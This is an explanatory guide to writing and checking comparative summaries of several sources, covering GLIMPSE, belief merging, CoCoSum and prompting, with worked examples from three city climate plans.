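A determinantal point process favors points that differ from one another, so it suits a merged summary of many repetitive sources, such as ten articles about a factory fire. It is less suitable for separate summaries of climate plans, because points can differ from one another without distinguishing their source from the other sources. Plan A's points on net zero, public transport and the sea wall all differ from one another. If the process is applied to plan A alone, it gives no basis for choosing the sea wall over the two points that plans B and C also contain.

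Discarding points that look alike can also remove one side of a disagreement. "The city will buy carbon offsets" and "The city will not buy carbon offsets" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together. The process would then treat the second as a repetition of the first. Checking similar points for contradictions before discarding any is a sensible precaution.

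Selecting points for variety can also favor errors. If nine articles report that a fire injured eight people and one mistakenly reports 800, the mistake may look like useful variety. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for how reliable each article is. This matters less when comparing official plans, because the aim is to report what each plan contains, but points selected from news or product reviews need a separate accuracy check.

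### Sentences that identify their source

GLIMPSE looks for sentences that would let a reader name the source they came from. It treats summarising as a game in which a speaker describes one of several objects and a listener has to work out which one. Darrin and colleagues based it on the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical theory of how people choose words that their listeners will understand. The method has five steps:

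1. Collect candidate sentences, either by copying them from the sources or by having a model write short summaries.
2. Use a summarising model to estimate how likely each sentence is as a summary of each source. Rescaling these figures to add up to 1 gives the listener's first guess about where the sentence came from.
3. Calculate how often a speaker would use each sentence to describe a given source, favouring the sentences that make the listener most likely to guess it.
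4. Update the listener's guess to allow for the speaker's choices, then repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
5. Score each sentence by how far the listener's final guess is from giving every source the same chance.

If s is a sentence, d is one of the sources and P(s | d) is the summarising model's probability, the listener's first guess is:

L(d | s) = P(s | d) / sum of P(s | d) over all sources

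The uniqueness score is then the uncertainty among N equally likely sources minus the uncertainty that remains after reading the sentence:

uniqueness(s) = log₂ N − H(s)

Here H(s) is the remaining uncertainty in bits, as in *COSMIC*. If a sentence fits k of the N sources equally well and none of the others, its score is log₂(N/k). With three plans, a sentence scores 1.58 if it fits only one, 0.58 if it fits two and 0 if it fits all three.

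The table shows one round of steps 3 and 4 for three candidate sentences, assuming that the general sentence about extreme weather fits plans A and C equally well and that there are no other candidates.

| Candidate sentence | First guess (A, B, C) | Score in bits | Guess after one round (A, B, C) | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city aims for net zero by 2050 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 11%, 63%, 25% | 0.31 |
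| The city will protect residents from extreme weather | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.58 | 31%, 0%, 69% | 0.69 |
| The city will build a sea wall | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.58 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.58 |

To describe plan A, the speaker chooses each sentence in proportion to the listener's chance of guessing A from it. Those chances are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which become 18%, 27% and 55% when rescaled to add up to 100%. For plan C, the speaker chooses the net-zero sentence 40% of the time and the extreme weather sentence 60% of the time. The speaker is therefore more than twice as likely to mention extreme weather when describing plan C as when describing plan A, so a listener who hears that sentence now gives plan C a 69% chance, up from 50%.

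People make this kind of inference too. Someone describing plan A would probably have mentioned the sea wall, so a vaguer sentence suggests another plan. But the inference works only if the listener knows which other sentences the speaker could have chosen. After one round, a mention of the net-zero target seems to suggest plan B, although all three plans contain it. A reader who sees only the finished comparison would not draw that conclusion, so the first guess may better predict what the reader will understand.

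An experiment by Darrin and colleagues points to a similar problem. Besides the version based on uniqueness, they tested one that picks the sentence the speaker would be most likely to use. In their automatic test, this speaker version was the worst of all the methods at identifying the source. The researchers suspect that the speaker and listener adapted to each other so closely that their choices became a private code, with little connection to what the sentences meant.

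### What the GLIMPSE tests show

GLIMPSE did better than a small Llama model in the human identification test described earlier, but worse in the automatic one. These results suggest that a well-chosen sentence can identify a peer review about as well as a long summary, but they don't establish which method is better.

Another result from the automatic test bears more directly on why summaries converge. Darrin and colleagues selected the sentences to which summarising models such as BART gave the highest probability. The test matched these sentences to the right review 37% of the time, compared with 46% for sentences chosen at random. BART is far older and smaller than current models, but one would expect this result if likely sentences tend to be those that fit many reviews.

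Choosing unusual sentences makes a summary harder to read. To compare GLIMPSE with ordinary methods, the researchers combined the three most common sentences with the three most distinctive ones. They then scored the summaries from 0 to 1 using a program trained to predict human ratings.

| Method | Grammar | Main ideas covered | Supported by the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
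| Copied sentences chosen by uniqueness | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Model-written sentences chosen by uniqueness | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Summary by a small Llama model | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Copying sentences greatly reduced fluency. Sentences written by a model avoided most of that loss and covered more of the main ideas, but they were less well supported by the reviews than Llama's summaries. They also lack the main advantage of copied sentences, which is that a reader can find the exact sentence in the source. The rating program had not been validated on scientific text, so these scores are only a rough guide.

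A sentence can also be unique for a trivial reason. In an example from three reviews of one paper, GLIMPSE selected a sentence that explains what the paper is about. Only one reviewer had described the paper in those terms, but the sentence expressed no opinion of it. Darrin and colleagues warn that a short, nonsensical sentence could score highly because no other review contains anything like it. Conversely, filler such as "Here are some comments" may appear to be a widely shared idea.

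In the same example, the summary puts selected sentences side by side without naming their sources. It describes the paper as well written and later describes the introduction as not well written. Both opinions are in the reviews, but the reader can't tell that they come from different reviewers.

GLIMPSE is most useful for pointing readers to the parts of a few sources they should compare, with each sentence still attached to its source. It was designed for the people who decide which papers a conference accepts, who need to see where reviewers agree and where they differ. It should not be used to make the final choice of what goes into a summary, because it doesn't account for how important each point is. For example, "This plan has 83 pages" could identify plan A as well as a sentence about its sea wall does, though the page count matters less.

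Most chat applications don't show the probabilities that GLIMPSE needs, but a reader with a record of each source can use the simpler formula. A point's score is log₂(N/k), where N is the number of sources and k is the number that contain the point. The score applies only to that set of sources. If a fourth city, D, also planned a sea wall, the score for "The city will build a sea wall" would fall from 1.58 to 1 bit, although plan A hadn't changed. Adding the wall's height, cost and deadline would make the point distinctive again.

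### One verdict from conflicting opinions

Belief merging deals with a different problem, in which sources give conflicting answers to the same questions. It comes from logic, where researchers use it to combine sets of statements that can't all be true. Aghaebe and colleagues applied it to short reviews of 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews per film.

Once a language model had recorded each critic's opinions of the seven aspects listed earlier, a program considered every possible combination of verdicts. There are 2⁷, or 128, combinations, each of which the researchers call a world. For each world w, the program counted how many individual opinions it contradicted:

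D(w) = sum over critics and aspects of |w's verdict − critic's opinion|

The program scored a positive verdict or opinion as 1 and a negative one as 0, so each disagreement between a verdict and an opinion added 1 to the total. It chose the set of verdicts with the smallest total. A language model then turned each verdict into a sentence and combined the sentences into a short review.

Suppose five critics review a film. Four like the plot and one doesn't, while two like the pacing and three don't. Taking one opinion on the plot and one on the pacing gives four possible combinations.

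| Verdict on the plot | Verdict on the pacing | Opinions contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Good | Bad | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Bad | Good | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Bad | Bad | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The program would choose a good plot and bad pacing, as would a majority vote on each aspect, although Aghaebe and colleagues present their method as an alternative to majority voting. The results match because the total is a sum of separate totals for each aspect. The program can minimize the sum only by minimizing each of them, which means choosing the majority verdict on every aspect. The detailed procedure allows all 128 worlds, so nothing links the verdict on one aspect to the verdict on another.

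The result could differ from a majority vote in two situations. If critics' opinions were scores between 0 and 1, the program would compare their average with 0.5, so a few strong objections could outweigh a larger number of mild approvals. A rule linking the aspects could also change the result, for example by ruling out any world in which a film succeeds overall despite a bad plot and script. The general theory allows such rules, but the film experiment used none.

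Voting on each aspect separately can even produce a description that nobody gave. Suppose three critics judge the plot, pacing and visuals, and each dislikes a different one but likes the other two. Two critics like each aspect and one doesn't, so the merged verdict praises all three, although every critic had a complaint.

### What belief merging loses

Aghaebe and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to score the finished summaries from 0 to 10 on several qualities, including contrast, or how clearly a summary expressed disagreement between critics. The table compares belief merging with a prompt that had each model combine the reviews directly.

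| Model | Reviews combined directly | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Belief merging greatly helped the two Llama models, made little difference to the Qwen models, and lowered GPT-5's score. A more elaborate prompt for combining the merged verdicts brought GPT-5 back only to 5.35. Part of the Llama models' difficulty was in writing a summary at all, apart from any trouble handling disagreement. For one film, both responded to the direct prompt with programming instructions or code. Giving a weak model seven short sentences to combine makes such failures less likely, regardless of how good the merging rule is.

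The high contrast scores are surprising, because the merged verdicts contain no record of disagreement. The writing model receives a 1 or a 0 for each aspect, so it gets the same 1 for pacing whether 48 critics like it and 46 dislike it or all 94 like it. The prompt for the final summary includes an instruction to describe differing perspectives fairly, but the model's input no longer contains the minority's opinions.

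The judge may have given credit for a different kind of contrast, between a film's good and bad aspects rather than between critics who disagree about the same aspect. For example, all five models' merged summaries of the film *The Words* praised the performances and visuals but criticised the plot and pacing. GPT-5's direct summary said that critics faulted the storytelling but gave the performances, particularly Jeremy Irons's, "some praise". It also said the film was about literary plagiarism, which none of the merged summaries mentioned.

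This loss of detail could itself make summaries of different films more alike. The writing prompt accepts only 128 patterns of verdicts, but the test included 914 films, so each pattern would cover at least seven films on average. The writing model would receive identical input for two films with the same pattern, even if one were a courtroom drama and the other a cartoon. The method is designed to produce a faithful overall verdict on one film, and Aghaebe and colleagues did not test whether it kept summaries of different films distinct.

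Missing opinions also cause problems in comparisons. The program ignores any aspect that a critic doesn't discuss, which is reasonable when dozens of other critics discuss it. Of the three climate plans, only city C's takes a position on carbon offsets, which it rejects. Because the other two plans don't contradict it, merging the plans would produce the verdict that all three cities reject offsets.

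Belief merging suits someone who needs a single answer to each of several fixed questions and wants to see the rule that produced it. A comparison needs each source's answers before they are merged. In the film example, "three of five critics found the pacing slow" shows that the critics disagreed and by how much. Naming the critics would also show whether the same people disliked the plot.

### Keeping shared and distinctive points in proportion

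Choosing four points from each climate plan by GLIMPSE's uniqueness score alone would keep the three distinctive points and only one shared point. As calculated earlier, two such summaries have an overlap of 1/7, or 0.14, compared with 0.33 for the full plans, so they exaggerate the differences. Ranking by frequency instead gives an overlap of 0.60, which understates the differences.

Keeping two shared and two distinctive points gives 2/6, or 0.33, the same as the plans. It works because half of each plan's points are shared, and so are half of each summary's. This holds more generally. Suppose two sources have n points each and share s of them, while their summaries have k points each and share x. The overlaps are equal when:

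x / (2k − x) = s / (2n − s)

Multiplying out and simplifying gives x = k × s/n. The summaries should therefore contain the same proportion of shared points as the sources. For the climate plans, x = 4 × 3/6 = 2.

The answer isn't always a whole number. Summaries with five points would need 2.5 shared ones. Two would give an overlap of 0.25 and three would give 0.43, so two is slightly closer to the original 0.33. When sources have different numbers of points, s/n differs between them, but the target can be calculated from their overlap J instead:

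x = 2k × J / (1 + J)

If plan A had six points and a longer plan had twelve, with three in common, they would share 3 of 15 distinct points, an overlap of 0.20. To match that overlap, two four-point summaries would need to share 8 × 0.20 / 1.20 ≈ 1.3 points, which rounds to one.

The summaries also have to include the same shared points. Suppose the summary of plan A includes net zero and public transport, while the summary of plan B includes public transport and the involvement of residents. Each summary has two shared points and two distinctive ones, but only one point appears in both, so their overlap is 1/7. The reader would wrongly conclude that the cities disagree about net zero and involving residents, so it is best to choose the shared points once, for the whole set.

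The calculation settles how many points of each kind to keep, and the record of priorities helps to decide which ones. For a national government that will fund one of the plans, a reasonable selection might be:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared points | Net zero by 2050, easier travel without a car | Net zero by 2050, easier travel without a car | Net zero by 2050, easier travel without a car |
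| Largest stated expense | Sea wall, €180 million | Heating network, €240 million | Street trees, €45 million |
| Another point that could affect the decision | Offer to buy 640 homes | Insulation of 9,000 homes, if the national government pays half | No carbon offsets, even if the city misses its target |

Choosing points only by expense would have left out City B's insulation promise, which depends on the reader's own money, and City C's refusal to buy offsets. A reader looking for measures to copy might replace the insulation promise with the ban on gas boilers, which would not change the overlap.

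Keeping shared and distinctive points in proportion is a good default for a reader who wants an overall picture. One shared point and three distinctive ones may suit a reader who already knows what the cities have in common, as long as the comparison makes clear that it omits other similarities. A point that could change the decision should be included even if it upsets the proportion.

The comparison has much more room for differences if it states each shared point once instead of repeating it for every city. Three separate summaries of four points each have room for twelve points in total. The three plans contain twelve different points, three that the cities share and nine that set them apart, so all of them would fit in the same space.

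## Writing the comparison and checking it against the sources

The easiest way to keep sources distinct in a comparison is to state what they share once, then give each source its own passage. The writer, whether a person or a model, still has to attribute each point to the right source, keep any conditions attached to it, and avoid inventing contrasts to fill the space. In most tests, detailed instructions help models do this only modestly, so someone has to check the draft against the sources.

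### Three forms of comparison

A merged text suits a reader who wants a single account of a subject, but it is the weakest form for keeping sources apart, because any sentence can blend several of them. Merging also doesn't seem to make the text easier to read. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that turns online discussions into news articles. For each topic, it writes a summary of the views in favour, a summary of the views against, and a third that merges the two. The writing checker Grammarly scored the merged summaries at 85.7 on average, compared with 90.2 for the summaries of views in favour, 93.5 for those of views against, and 88.1 for both placed one after the other. Only the gap between the merged summaries and the summaries of views against is larger than the margins of error, and the scores measure only how the text reads.

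A table keeps sources visibly separate by giving each its own column, but its cells can come out alike as easily as paragraphs can. Attri, Attri and colleagues (2025), in *"This Suits You the Best"*, had models write tables comparing three products that a shop had recommended to a customer. One table, by the small model Qwen2-7B, compares three pairs of Adidas shoes. The row for advantages hides the differences between them by listing all three as comfortable, two as stylish and two as eco-friendly. Under drawbacks, the table lists a weight that may vary by size for the third pair, but this is true of any shoe, so it isn't a real difference. The prices, from 1,959 to 3,999 rupees, are far more useful. Tables work best for facts like these, which every source states and which fit in a few words.

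The third form has one summary of what the sources share and, for each source, a summary of what is distinctive about it. *Comparative Opinion Summarization via Collaborative Decoding* (Iso, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this form for hotel reviews, along with CoCoSum, a system that writes all the summaries. Someone choosing between two hotels gets one text about what guests praise or criticise at both, and one for each hotel about what sets it apart.

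### How CoCoSum raises distinctive words

CoCoSum changes the probabilities from which a model picks each word. To write the distinctive summary of hotel A, it calculates how likely each possible next word is given the reviews of A, and how likely the same word would be given the reviews of B. It then favours words that are likelier for A:

new probability(word) ∝ p_A(word) × (p_A(word) / p_B(word))^δ

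Here p_A and p_B are the two probabilities, both calculated after the same opening words, and δ sets the strength of the contrast. If δ is 0, the reviews of B have no effect.

Suppose a model is writing the distinctive summary of climate plan A and has got as far as "The city's main aim is to". The table shows the probabilities of three possible next words before and after the adjustment.

| Next word | Given plan A | Given plan B | Adjusted, δ = 0.5 | Adjusted, δ = 1 |
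|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reach" (net zero) | 50% | 50% | 37% | 21% |
| "stop" (flooding) | 30% | 5% | 54% | 75% |
| "improve" (transport) | 20% | 45% | 10% | 4% |

"Stop" is six times as likely given plan A, so with a δ of 1 its weight rises sixfold. "Reach" is equally likely given either plan, so its weight doesn't change, but its share falls because the weight of "stop" has risen.

A ratio can also be very large for a word that is extremely unlikely given either source. CoCoSum avoids this by considering only the most likely words that together cover 90% of the probability. This removes nonsense but ignores importance, so a distinctive but trivial detail can still end up in the summary, as it can with GLIMPSE.

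The summary of shared opinions needed a different correction. Iso and colleagues found that models trained for this task tended to write summaries so generic that they could describe any two hotels. CoCoSum therefore adds in the words that are likely for either hotel separately:

new probability(word) ∝ p_both(word) + γ × (p_A(word) + p_B(word))

Here p_both is the probability given both sets of reviews, and γ sets how much is added. Summaries of climate plans carry the same risk. "The cities want to cut emissions" describes the common ground less well than "all three cities aim for net zero by 2050".

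The researchers tested CoCoSum on 18 pairs of hotels, with eight reviews per hotel. The table shows how people judged its summaries with and without the adjusted probabilities.

| Judgement | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Content that overlaps | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| Content the reviews fully support | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| Content the reviews don't support | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Informativeness | 2.80 | 2.81 |
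| Coherence | 4.19 | 4.10 |

The adjustment halved the overlap with almost no loss of quality. But an ordinary summariser that handled each hotel separately had an overlap of 64.5%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system. Training on examples seems to have helped a great deal. On a 100-point scale where summaries score higher if they share fewer words, training on 20 sets of human-written comparisons raised the score from 57.6 to 71.7 without the adjustment. The adjustment alone raised it only to 66.0, and the two together raised it to 74.0, slightly above the 71.8 for human-written summaries. A system that exceeds the human score may be exaggerating the differences, though it may also be using more varied words.

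Most chat applications don't let users adjust probabilities like this. Users can get some of the same effect by putting all the sources in one request and asking for what appears in only one of them. The student-post system described earlier works this way, with contrasting posts in its prompt. According to *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, it also writes ten versions of each summary and keeps the one whose embedding is closest to their average. This guards against an occasional bad version, but it favours the most typical of the ten, so it would be a poor method without the contrasting posts.

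### What to ask for

A request to "summarise these" gives a model no instructions for handling disagreement between sources. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) tested four prompts on conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about the Night Attack, a 1462 battle between Vlad the Impaler and the Ottoman Empire. An LLM judge scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

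| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| State what each source says, and do not resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain request, the model often adopted one side's version, for example on whether the attack had succeeded. Any of the other prompts nearly eliminated this problem, so the exact wording may matter less than including something that leads the model to report both accounts. The last prompt's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Creanga and colleagues defined neutrality as attributing claims to each side without endorsing either, which is almost exactly what that prompt asks for. The test also covered only one event.

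Asking for balance in general terms does much less. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 questions, each with web pages that disagreed about the answer. They measured the share of claims in the answers that some pages supported and others contradicted. A careful answer lowers this share by acknowledging both sides. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share was 51.3% with an ordinary prompt, 50.4% with a prompt for balance and 50.2% with a stronger version. For Qwen3-32B, the stronger version raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%. The two studies used different measures, so their results aren't directly comparable. But "state what each source says" gives the model something to do in every sentence, whereas "be balanced" describes the answer as a whole.

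Models may not mention a conflict even when they can recognise it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports a test in which models were told to play two incompatible characters. When asked directly whether the characters were compatible, the models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of responses. When given a task to carry out, they raised it in only half, and in only 7% did they state that the characters were incompatible. The test used conflicting instructions rather than conflicting sources, but the result is a good reason to ask "where do these sources disagree?" separately, before asking for the comparison.

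As the factory fire example showed, not all conflicts should be handled the same way. According to *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), an answer should set out the different views when sources differ in opinion, but use the latest information when they conflict because a fact has changed. Creanga and colleagues add that averaging is wrong even for plain facts. If one source reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a figure in between matches neither.

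### What longer prompts achieve

Kampen, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Comparative Narrative Analysis*, tested how much detail a comparison prompt needs. They took five pairs of political news articles and asked GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 for four kinds of summary: everything in both articles, what the two shared, what was unique to each, and where the two conflicted. They worded each request in four ways, from a one-sentence instruction (level 1) to a list of sub-tasks with guidance on what makes a good answer (level 4). Twenty people rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

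The most detailed prompt (level 4) scored highest for all three models, but the gains were small. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.88 at level 1, 3.81 at level 2 and 4.00 at level 4. Levels 1 to 3 did not differ significantly from one another.

The raters also scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher on general qualities, such as fluency, than on the quality each task required, such as distinctiveness in the summaries of unique content. So a comparison can read well but do little to compare the sources. Finding shared content was the hardest task for PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which both averaged 3.44 on it.

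The study's 24,000 ratings cover only five pairs of articles and three models that are now very old. Kampen and colleagues also note that their result contrasts with that of an earlier benchmark by Salvador and colleagues on summarising the content that texts share, which used automatic scores instead of human raters. How much a detailed prompt appears to help may therefore depend on whether people or automatic metrics score the summaries.

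Tests with newer models also showed modest gains. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tests several ways of prompting its five models on 120 items. People compared the results with human summaries, and the table shows how often the human summary won.

| Prompt | Informativeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | 75% | 74% |
| Detailed instructions | 71% | 68% |
| Detailed instructions, listing the main claims first | 66% | 65% |
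| Detailed instructions, then correcting the draft | 69% | 64% |

Every addition helped the models, but none came close to closing the gap. Only one of the five collections involved several sources. Its detailed prompt included instructions to cover points found in only some of the articles, and to give both versions of a conflicting fact rather than just the most repeated one. The main study used that prompt, and human summaries of the same articles still scored about 0.4 points higher for informativeness on the five-point scale.

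### When separate steps are worth the cost

A strong current model with a good prompt is usually enough for a few short sources that fit easily into one request, if the reader can check the answer against them. Adding more steps can make the results worse. For example, belief merging lowered GPT-5's scores on film reviews.

Separate steps are more useful when the sources are long or numerous, or when a mistake would be serious. People outperform models by more on long documents, so an 80-page plan needs its own request and its own record of key points. Listing the main claims before writing gave the largest gain in informativeness in the test above. A record of key points serves the same purpose, and a person can check it. Looking for contrasts as a separate step also seems to help. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs*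 (2026) describes a system that first lists how the facts in a set of articles are related. When the list included relations such as "contradicts" and "differs from", the summaries scored higher on both collections tested, though one of the three gains on English news was only from 0.12 to 0.15.

Working in steps can be faster. Attri and colleagues first condensed each product's description, specifications and reviews into a short summary, then wrote the comparison from the summaries. This took 9.99 seconds on average, compared with 16.55 when working from the raw data. But a detail left out of the first summary can't return in the comparison, so a record with quotations is a safer intermediate step than a prose summary.

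### A sample prompt and two answers

The following prompt is for the national government that will fund one of the three climate plans. It goes in the same request as the plans or the records made from them.

> Compare the climate plans of cities A, B and C for an official who will decide which one the national government funds. First, list every point that could affect the decision, with the city's name, a word-for-word quotation and the page number. In a second list, put any matter on which the plans contradict each other. Then write the comparison in no more than 250 words. Start with what all three plans contain, giving each shared point once. Next, write one paragraph per city about up to three points that appear only in its plan, starting with its largest expense. End with any difference that matters especially to a national government. Name the city whenever you describe a difference,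 and keep amounts, deadlines, conditions and exceptions. If the plans conflict, give each city's position, and do not choose one, average them or follow the majority. If a plan does not mention something, do not treat this as opposition. Do not describe a city as "more ambitious", "the most committed" or similar unless you can quote figures from every plan that show it.

The instruction to write fewer points if there are fewer is important, because a fixed quota encourages a model to invent a point to fill it. A user with a good comparison from an earlier project could add it as an example, since examples helped CoCoSum so much. The example should be about a different subject so that its contents don't leak into the answer.

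A flat answer, of the kind a request to "summarise these plans" might produce, would be:

> All three cities are committed to reaching net zero by 2050, with a strong focus on sustainable transport and community involvement. City A takes an ambitious approach to climate resilience, City B emphasises greener development, and City C prioritises the wellbeing of its residents. Each plan offers a solid basis for funding, although costs and risks vary.

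The second sentence looks like a comparison, but its descriptions are nearly interchangeable. City C's cooling centres are also a form of climate resilience, and a sea wall also protects residents' wellbeing. The last sentence conceals the one fact an official most needs, which is that City B expects the national government to pay for something. A good answer would be:

> All three cities aim for net-zero emissions by 2050, plan to make it easier to travel by public transport, on foot and by bicycle, and want residents to help carry out the plan. City A's largest expense is a €180 million sea wall, 4.2 kilometres long and due by 2031. The city will also offer to buy 640 homes in the flood zone, though no owner has to sell, and from 2028 will allow no new buildings on land less than 3 metres above sea level. City B's largest expense is a €240 million heating network, which will connect 38,000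 flats by 2033. The city will insulate 9,000 council homes by 2030, but only if the national government pays half; the other two cities make no promises that depend on national money. From 2029, City B will ban gas boilers in new buildings, except hospitals. City C's largest expense is €45 million for 25,000 street trees by 2030, half of them in the five hottest districts. The city will open 60 public cooling centres on days with a forecast above 35 °C. It will buy no carbon offsets, even if it misses its target, while the other two plans take no position on offsets.

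This contains all twelve points in about 200 words. Real plans have far more than six points each, so the writer would have to choose among them.

### Invented and inflated differences

A model prompted to find differences may report some that don't exist. The mildest kind is a contrast between two wordings of the same fact. If plan A's target is "by 2050" and plan B's is "by the middle of the century", a model may describe A's as firmer. A marking guide in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) doesn't count it as a real conflict when one source gives more detail, phrases the same fact differently, or adds compatible facts. Extra detail can still be worth reporting, since a plan with a budget differs from one without, but the comparison should describe it as extra detail, not as a disagreement.

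False rankings are harder to spot. When five models each wrote an abstract of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, its authors found eight errors, four of which were false comparisons. Kimi K2.5 wrote that GPT and Claude were the most similar in style, with near-identical profiles, but the paper describes a general similarity between models and never names a most similar pair. Qwen3.5 invented a statement about which fact-checking method showed the largest gap. GPT-5.4 named Claude as the model closest to human quality, ahead of GPT, but the paper reports that GPT was closest. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a finding about which scores were most affected when models judged their own work. The prompt had told all five models not to go beyond what the paper explicitly stated. Words such as "most" and "closest" are therefore worth checking separately.

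The largest study of such errors in summaries of several documents is *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to list what sets of two to ten documents contained on a given topic. The documents were artificial news articles and conversations, written from known lists of points, so the researchers could tell which points belonged in each answer. Up to 45% of the content in the models' answers was wrong for news and up to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents.

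Little of the content that the study calls hallucinated was made up. When the researchers examined more than 700 points by hand, they classed between 0% and 9% of each model's errors on news as fabrications. Most of the rest were off topic, repetitive, or so general that they added nothing. In a comparison, those general points make different sources look alike.

The models also had trouble telling which points were shared. When the researchers asked only for points that appeared in more than one document, the error rate on news rose by about 10 percentage points. In the hand-checked news summaries, well over half of the errors in this condition were points that appeared in only one document. Such errors create false agreement between sources, and the same confusion could create false contrasts if a model attributes a shared point to only one source.

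The clearest inventions came when Belem and colleagues asked models about topics that were related to the documents but never discussed in them. The models were told to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing to report, but GPT-3.5 still wrote a summary in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 did so least often, in about 29%. Most models did worse as the number of documents grew. An official who asks for each city's policy on carbon offsets could therefore receive three policies when only one exists.

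These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably invent less. The researchers also tried cleaning up the answers afterwards. Asking a model to delete off-topic or repeated points barely changed overall quality, and sometimes lowered it because the model deleted correct points too. Keeping only the first five points worked best, though the gain was under 3 percentage points. Filtering a draft without going back to the sources therefore helps little.

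### Checking the draft

The first check below catches the most serious errors, and the last shows whether the comparison is useful. They all work on drafts written by either a person or a model.

**Every sentence that sets one source apart needs a supporting quotation from that source.** A sentence fails this check if no such quotation exists, if the quotation supports only a weaker claim, or if it contains a condition that the draft has dropped. "City B will insulate 9,000 council homes" fails because it drops a condition. A ranking needs a quotation from every source it covers, since plan B alone can't show that City B is spending the most.

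Tools that link their answers to passages make this check easier and may make fewer errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, a small 2025 test using questions about a set of documents, found errors in 2 of 15 answers from NotebookLM, which cites its sources, compared with 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. Answers with one error usually had more, so a single failed quotation is a reason to check the whole draft again.

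**Writing "only A" requires searching the other sources first.** A quotation from plan A shows that City A will build a sea wall, but not that the other cities won't. The writer therefore needs to search plans B and C for "sea wall" and its likely synonyms, such as "flood barrier", "dyke" and "coastal defence". If a model does the search, it should quote what it finds, and those quotations need the same check as the ones in the record.

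*ConflictScore* offers a good way to organise this. Many fact-checking programs treat all the sources as one text, so a claim passes if any source supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues instead label every claim against every document separately, as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. On 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether the documents conflicted 93% of the time, although it missed about a tenth of the real conflicts. The same labels show how a comparison may word each point:

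| Point | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net zero by 2050 | Supports | Supports | Supports | "All three cities" |
| Sea wall | Supports | Silent | Silent | "Only City A" |
| Refusal to buy offsets | Silent | Silent | Supports | "Only City C" |

*ConflictScore* would not count "The cities refuse to buy offsets" as a conflict, because no plan contradicts it. A comparison needs a stricter rule. A claim with "all three" needs support from every plan, and a claim with "only" needs support from one plan and a search of the rest.

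The draft fails this check when the search finds a similar passage elsewhere, but a more precise version may still be right. For example, if plan B says the city "may consider coastal defences", the accurate claim is that only City A has committed to a sea wall, with a budget and a deadline.

**Rerunning the request with the inputs reordered can show whether position affects the comparison.** A model may give more weight to whichever source comes first, so three plans need at least three runs, with each plan first once. Position is affecting the result if the same city always gets less space when it comes last, or if a difference appears in one order and vanishes in another. Answers also vary by chance, so it helps to run one of the orders twice. If those two runs differ as much as runs in different orders do, the differences probably come from chance variation in what the model includes,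 not from position.

A point that appears in every run can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Points that appear in only some runs are worth looking up in the record to see whether they matter enough to keep.

**Swapping the names tests whether the stated differences are specific.** You can swap the cities' names in about half of the sentences that describe differences, then ask someone who knows the plans to mark which sentences are wrong. If only City A plans a sea wall, they should notice the error in "City B will build a sea wall." They won't notice one in "City B takes an ambitious approach to climate resilience," because that could describe either city. With 20 sentences, a reader who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

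The writer should rewrite or delete sentences that readers can't match to a source. But readers may miss a swap in a sentence full of figures because they don't know the plans well enough, so they should have the records at hand. Before readers see the sentences, the writer should remove stray clues such as "harbour", as in the source-identification test.
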